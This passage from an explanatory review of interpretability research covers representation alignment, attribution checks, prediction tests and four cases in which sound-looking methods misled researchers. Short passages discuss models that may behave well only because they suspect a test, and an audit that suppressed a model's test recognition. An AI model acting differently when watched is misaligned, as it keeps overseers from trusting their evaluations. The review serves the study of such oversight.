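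*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this accuracy is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complex, because any network can then be aligned perfectly with any algorithm. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output has some activation that produces it.

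An unrestricted map can contain the algorithm itself. Suppose a researcher changes "the repeated name came first" from true to false and uses the map to find the corresponding activation. The map can identify the input, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and return any activation that makes the network produce that answer. Swapping in that activation produces the predicted answer even though the network never computed whether the repeated name came first.

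This also happens in practice. With complex maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the name task in language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that could not do the task. In another task, earlier experiments had found the first layer easiest to align, but this difference between layers disappeared with more powerful maps.

The proof does not apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but a linear map would miss information that some networks appear to encode non-linearly. Linear maps can also give unsound results, such as the direction that DAS found in an MLP with random weights. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they found that simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as training progressed. Researchers could therefore report accuracy for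 maps of several complexities, on both the trained network and random ones, much as careful researchers do for probes.

### Checking attribution scores against interventions

Xie and Al-Moubayed used interventions to test SHAP scores for SAE latents. They trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 32,768 latents in GPT-2 Small, and used SHAP to score how much each latent contributed to the classifiers' predictions. They then ablated or steered individual latents and measured the change in how likely GPT-2 was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful".

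On one classifier, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But SHAP's scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects of interventions, and did not reliably predict their direction. The comparison may be unfair to SHAP, which explains the classifier, while the interventions measure effects in GPT-2. If the classifier relies on latents that GPT-2 doesn't use, SHAP could describe the classifier correctly and still fail to predict those effects.

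To test cases with a known cause, they made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits. One edit added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and the other deleted the only emotional word. SHAP's AUC for identifying the latents whose strength had changed was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520, close to chance, for deletions. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions, so a weaker response to deletions can't explain SHAP's lower AUC on them.

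Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many latents slightly instead of a few strongly. It may also matter that an attribution method has little to score in a latent that has just switched off. In either case, a low score does not show that a deletion had no effect. The AUC also measures only whether SHAP finds latents that changed, not whether those latents altered the output. On the second question, the correlation between SHAP's scores for each sentence and the effects of ablation was 0.54 for insertions and 0.25 for deletions.

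### Predicting natural behaviour

We can also test an explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict what a model will do, which does not require a planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

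The experimenters turned these investigations into claims that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. The labels therefore come from measured behaviour rather than from anyone's opinion of an explanation. A language model read the conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. These are the AUCs on 1,294 claims:

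| Predictor | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions substantially worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with more tool calls or more activations per call.

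The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the causal relationship for only 0.6% of sampled true claims. A judge found at least one supporting clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. These clues were mostly redundant with the conversation, since adding them to the prediction made from it raised the AUC by only 0.001.

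Some descriptions were misleading. Gemma once called a tool with the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from another tool's default setting. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference, though it had predicted correctly without the NLA. Overall, the NLA made Opus more likely to predict no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

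The predictor could not use patching or steering, because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment being predicted. The experimenters also selected behaviours with clear causes in the prompt, which a capable reader can often spot without help. The tools have done better at revealing planted behaviours, where the clue is often a concept that doesn't appear in the prompt. CHIVE is therefore good evidence that these tools add little for finding which part of a prompt caused a behaviour, but weaker evidence about their use in finding hidden goals.

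Defenders of the tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by describing four published NLA case studies to two older Claude models without revealing the causes. In the case where Opus 4.6 reported 491 although its tool had returned 492, both models put the published cause first in all ten attempts. For all four cases, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. If a model can guess the right cause from the behaviour alone, the harder task is to tell that cause apart from the wrong guesses.

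### Beliefs that nobody can observe

Editing the prompt can show what caused a behaviour, but not what the model believed. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. A researcher can't check directly whether the model had that suspicion, but can predict how certain changes should affect it. Making the scenario more realistic should reduce it, and adding an obvious sign of a test should increase it. If a tool has found a direction that represents the suspicion, suppressing that direction should make the model behave more as it does when it believes a situation is real.

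A tool whose readings were unrelated to the suspicion would have a one-in-eight chance of getting the direction of change right in all three tests. If a sound tool would always get them right, passing all three has a likelihood ratio of 8, enough to raise confidence in the tool from 50% to 89%. But this assumes that errors on the three tests are independent, and they probably aren't. A tool that responds to artificial-looking text would pass the first two tests whatever the model believed. In the third, suppressing the tool's direction might change the model's behaviour simply by disturbing the model, so the test needs a random direction of equal length for comparison.

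A change in the predicted direction also doesn't establish the size of the effect. If the share of descriptions that mention a test falls from 40% to 20% when a scenario becomes more realistic, this doesn't show that the model suspected a test in 40% of the original runs. Nor does it show that suspicion caused the good behaviour, because the added realism may have changed the behaviour in some other way. A stricter check would use scenarios that look equally artificial to an outside reader but give the model different reasons to suspect a test. A tool that only responds to how artificial the text looks should find no difference between them.

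## Documented cases in which a sound-looking method misled people

Many of the failures described above came from toy networks or from experiments built to provoke them. In the four cases below, people were already relying on a kind of evidence when someone showed, or claimed to show, that it was misleading. The fourth case is still disputed, and the alleged mistake is the opposite of the one in the other three, because researchers may have wrongly concluded that part of a network made no sense.

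### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

A neuron is a single unit of a network, and its output is one number in an activation. Researchers often work out what a neuron represents by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they share. This had worked well for image classifiers, and Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried it on a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran 164,246 questions from Quora through BERT and ranked them by how strongly each activated neuron 221 in the last layer. Several of the top questions were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to represent song titles.

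The same neuron appeared to respond to different things in other text. The top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date and described an event, such as talks about a football stadium in 2006 or an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket. Each set has an obvious theme, so someone who saw only one set would have had little reason to doubt that its theme explained the neuron.

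To measure how often a neuron's top-activating sentences share a theme, the experimenters showed pairs of annotators sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in the activation space, and 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. A clear theme is therefore no evidence that a neuron means more than an arbitrary direction does, although comparing neurons only with random sentences would make the patterns look real. Across the study's four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different themes on average.

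Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the few that lie furthest out in any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic, whatever the direction represents. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the neighbours at the edge differ between datasets. Outliers contribute too. The most distant 1% of Quora questions supplied 48% of the top activations, but the themes remained after the experimenters removed the most distant 10%. The annotators may also have imagined some of the themes, since one averaged 1.6 patterns per set while two others found about 0.6.

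Some directions did keep a meaning across the datasets. The experimenters sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Only 2 of the 120 possible orderings are steady, so chance alone would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. Such trends appeared for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce a steady trend in all four for about one pair in 13 million. Those 1.9% are therefore good evidence of stable directions, but most trends found in one dataset did not carry over to the others.

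Testing on a second dataset or comparing against a set of random directions would have exposed the false labels at the start, but a control that used only random sentences would have supported them. The automated interpretability scores that researchers now use for SAE latents can miss the same error if the test passages come from the dataset used to generate the description.

### Shortcuts that users don't already suspect

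Saliency maps have a reputation for revealing when a classifier relies on a shortcut. In 2016, for example, LIME showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But in some of the studies that reported success, people knew about the shortcut in advance. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations also help an engineer who doesn't know what to look for.

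Researchers planted shortcuts in classifiers for bone age, knee arthritis and dog breeds. For bone age, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. For other models, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. A model counted as relying on a cue if adding it to other images switched the prediction to the class paired with that cue in training more than 85% of the time. It counted as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every class and all three cues. The researchers had therefore confirmed that the planted behaviour was present, which made the study a positive control.

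They then compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. These are the similarities (SSIM) for images that contain the tag:

| Method | Bone age, model uses tag | Bone age, model ignores tag | Dog breeds, model uses tag | Dog breeds, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
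| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model uses it, which made the method look good. On dog photographs, however, they highlight it almost as much when the model does not use it, and the plain gradient highlights it slightly more. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original random-weight test, scored highest in every column. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

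An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at images without one. On such X-rays, the gradient maps of the two kinds of model had a similarity of 0.37, which is weak by the study's rule of thumb. The maps therefore differ, but an engineer has only one of the models and can't know what its maps should look like.

The experimenters also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept defined with examples. Half of the conditions included an explicit warning about possible shortcuts.

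Without the warning, the median rating for a flawed model was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who saw any of the explanations. With the warning, it was 4 for predictions alone, 3 for SmoothGrad and for training images, and 2 for TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. That is slightly harsh, since the median rating with SmoothGrad or TCAV was a point lower for a flawed model than for a sound one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, which is not low enough to keep a flawed medical model from being used.

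In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues found related problems among professionals. They observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools to look for common faults in data and models, and surveyed 197 data scientists. One tool was the SHAP software package, and the other fitted generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. The data scientists over-trusted and misused both tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. For the additive models, the charts show the model's actual calculation, so misreading them is the reader's error rather than a silent failure of the method, and a check on the explanation alone would not have found it.

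*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective* shows that a test with a planted shortcut, a matching model that doesn't use it, and a user who doesn't know about it would have caught the problem with attribution earlier. The case against the methods themselves is less certain, because *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that the study's similarity measures are hard to interpret and to compare between methods. *EDS* also reports that explanations often contain information about an unknown shortcut, but in a form that people can't see. If so, the failure resembles the one in AuditBench, where tools produced evidence that the investigating agent did not use.

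### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

SAEs seemed to offer a way to build detectors that don't rely on shortcuts. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should keep working on inputs unlike its training data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on SAEs. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that they had guided this work with "pretty mediocre metrics" for how well an SAE could reconstruct a model in an interpretable way. The metrics gave the team something to improve, but Nanda doesn't think they learned much in the first half of that year.

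*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025) describes the team's next test, which used SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

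Tests on familiar prompts alone would have revealed no problem with the 20-latent detector. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and this probe also did worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had therefore discarded some relevant information, even though its reconstruction was good by the usual measures.

This doesn't prove that the latents had the wrong labels. A latent can respond to a real feature and still be a poor detector of the wider concept, for instance because of feature absorption. The error was to treat good reconstruction and readable latents as signs that an SAE would be useful. A probe trained on labelled data and tested on a different kind of data would have exposed this error much sooner, and it is one of the easiest baselines to run. But DeepMind's result doesn't show that linear probes generalise reliably,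 since the deception probes that failed on new datasets were also linear.

The team made SAEs a lower priority and changed how it chose its projects. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists empirical feedback as one part of the new approach. According to Nanda, researchers start from a long-term goal and pick a measurable proxy task that they can study on current models. They can still explore freely, but after about two weeks they look for an objective task to confirm that they have found something true and useful.

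One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment in tests, but it had become much better at recognising them. The auditors took the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on one that announced a real user, and subtracted this from the model's activations. This seemed to stop the model from recognising tests, so they could rerun their evaluations. Nanda contrasts this simple method with years of attempts at near-complete understanding of models, which contributed nothing to it.

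Nanda still thinks SAEs are good at suggesting explanations that nobody expected, but do worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows the concept. AuditBench partly supports the first claim, since an SAE helped agents find one hidden behaviour but not another. Newer evidence on the second claim comes from individual neurons, which also require no labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison with trained classifiers is the relevant one for someone who has labels, though keyword search is a fairer baseline when none exist.

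### Cats, cars and a V shape

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because neurons seemed unreadable. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made it well known. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction for newcomers, adds cat legs and presents the neuron as *polysemantic*, meaning that several different features can activate it strongly. Pictures optimised to activate the neuron contained recognisable parts of cats and cars, and nobody had found a link between them.

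The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its features represents unrelated features with the same neurons, because those features rarely interfere with each other. If so, the grouping of features within a neuron would be almost arbitrary, and researchers would have to separate the features, for example with an SAE, before studying anything else.

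In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who helped produce the original reading, argued that it was a mistake. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues more broadly that most apparent polysemanticity has ordinary causes. One is that neurons come to detect related things during training, as when one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Another is that weak tools and faults in InceptionV1's design made its later layers look worse than they were. After making ordinary improvements to the design, while keeping the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

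For language models, the essay gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, and estimates that about 90% of the halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

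*Media Monitor* also reports replies from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some people have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

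If Cammarata is right, researchers accepted that the objects were unrelated because they had not found the relation. But the new reading could be wrong in the same way as the BERT labels. Most pairs of objects have some shape in common, and a person who looks for one after seeing the pictures will probably find it. A better test would use new images. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to a V on a plain background and respond much less to cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V. It would also help to know how often people find a shared shape for two randomly chosen object classes.

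Even if the neuron does detect a V, someone who reads only that neuron can't tell whether the image contains a cat or a car, so Potts's second point has some force. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can also both be right, because a researcher could know what 90% of a model's neurons mainly do and still understand very little of how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

Work published in November supports parts of the essay but doesn't settle the dispute. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they contribute to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B looks incoherent from its inputs, which include a question about password-cracking software and one about a Gospel. In both cases it contributes the name John, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In about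 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't rule out neurons that contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the parts of a Qwen model they pruned, and the model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed for each token when allowed the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, someone would have to read more of them in a larger model.

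The BERT case also suggests that a neuron description that works on ordinary text still needs testing on other kinds of text. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, researchers originally wanted to understand networks in order to predict what they do in unfamiliar situations.

### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Evidence that looked good | What exposed the problem | Check that could have caught it earlier |
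|---|---|---|---|
| BERT neurons | A clear theme in the top sentences | Other datasets | A second dataset, or random directions |
| Attribution and unknown shortcuts | Maps that highlighted shortcuts people already knew about | Planted shortcuts and users without a warning | A blind positive control with a matching normal model |
| SAE detectors of harmful intent | Good reconstruction and readable latents | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt | A labelled linear probe as a baseline |
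| Cat-and-car neuron (disputed) | Recognisable cats and cars in the strongest images | A V shape that both may share | New images that contain a V but no cat or car |

In the first three cases, the original evidence came from a narrow range of inputs, and testing on a wider range exposed the problem. The original evidence was usually accurate. Neuron 221 does respond to questions about songs, and the maps do highlight the tag. People went wrong when they assumed that the description would hold elsewhere, or that it would look different if the model behaved differently.

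These cases don't show how often interpretability methods fail. Suppose researchers have published 1,000 explanations and ten are known to be wrong. There could be 20 wrong explanations, of which researchers have caught half, or 500, of which they have caught 2%. Telling which is closer to the truth requires knowing how likely researchers are to catch a wrong explanation, and that depends on whether they have a check that can reveal it.

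The known failures are probably the easier ones to reveal. Researchers could test the BERT result on other datasets, the saliency maps with planted cues and the SAEs with labelled prompts. Experimenters also knew part of the answer in the cases of the truth probes that followed Alice's opinion, the patched direction in an MLP with random weights and the autoencoders that started from false descriptions. None of the four cases involves a claim about what a model secretly suspects or intends, and errors in such claims can't be exposed as directly. False verdicts of "uninterpretable" may be underrepresented too, because they give people a reason to stop looking; the cat-and-car reading, if it was wrong, went uncorrected for six years.

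### Whether the field is correcting itself

A more optimistic view is that these cases show researchers in a young field finding and fixing their mistakes. In three of the four, the people who exposed the problem had held the mistaken belief themselves, or say they had. Bolukbasi and colleagues found clear meanings for many neurons in their first experiments and discovered the illusion when they tried to confirm them. DeepMind's team published its own negative results, and Cammarata reexamined an interpretation he had helped to establish. Criticism has also been quick and specific. For example, inneratom-ai extended the sparsity test to 23 models within three weeks of the companion paper. Even Wu and colleagues, who rejected the claim that patching a single direction produces illusions, agreed that the examples had advanced the field.

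*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares interpretability to psychology, where common research practices had produced many false positives. Psychologists responded by registering their hypotheses before collecting data, using larger samples and correcting for multiple tests. Some journals also began to accept studies based on their design, before anyone knew the results.

Interpretability research lacks an estimate of how often its published explanations fail. Psychologists learned how serious their replication problem was by repeating studies that nobody had selected for being wrong. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published repeats of 100 studies from three journals, and only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. Interpretability researchers could similarly take a random sample of published explanations and test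 each one on a second dataset, against random directions and against a simple baseline. This would give a failure rate for the errors that those checks can detect.
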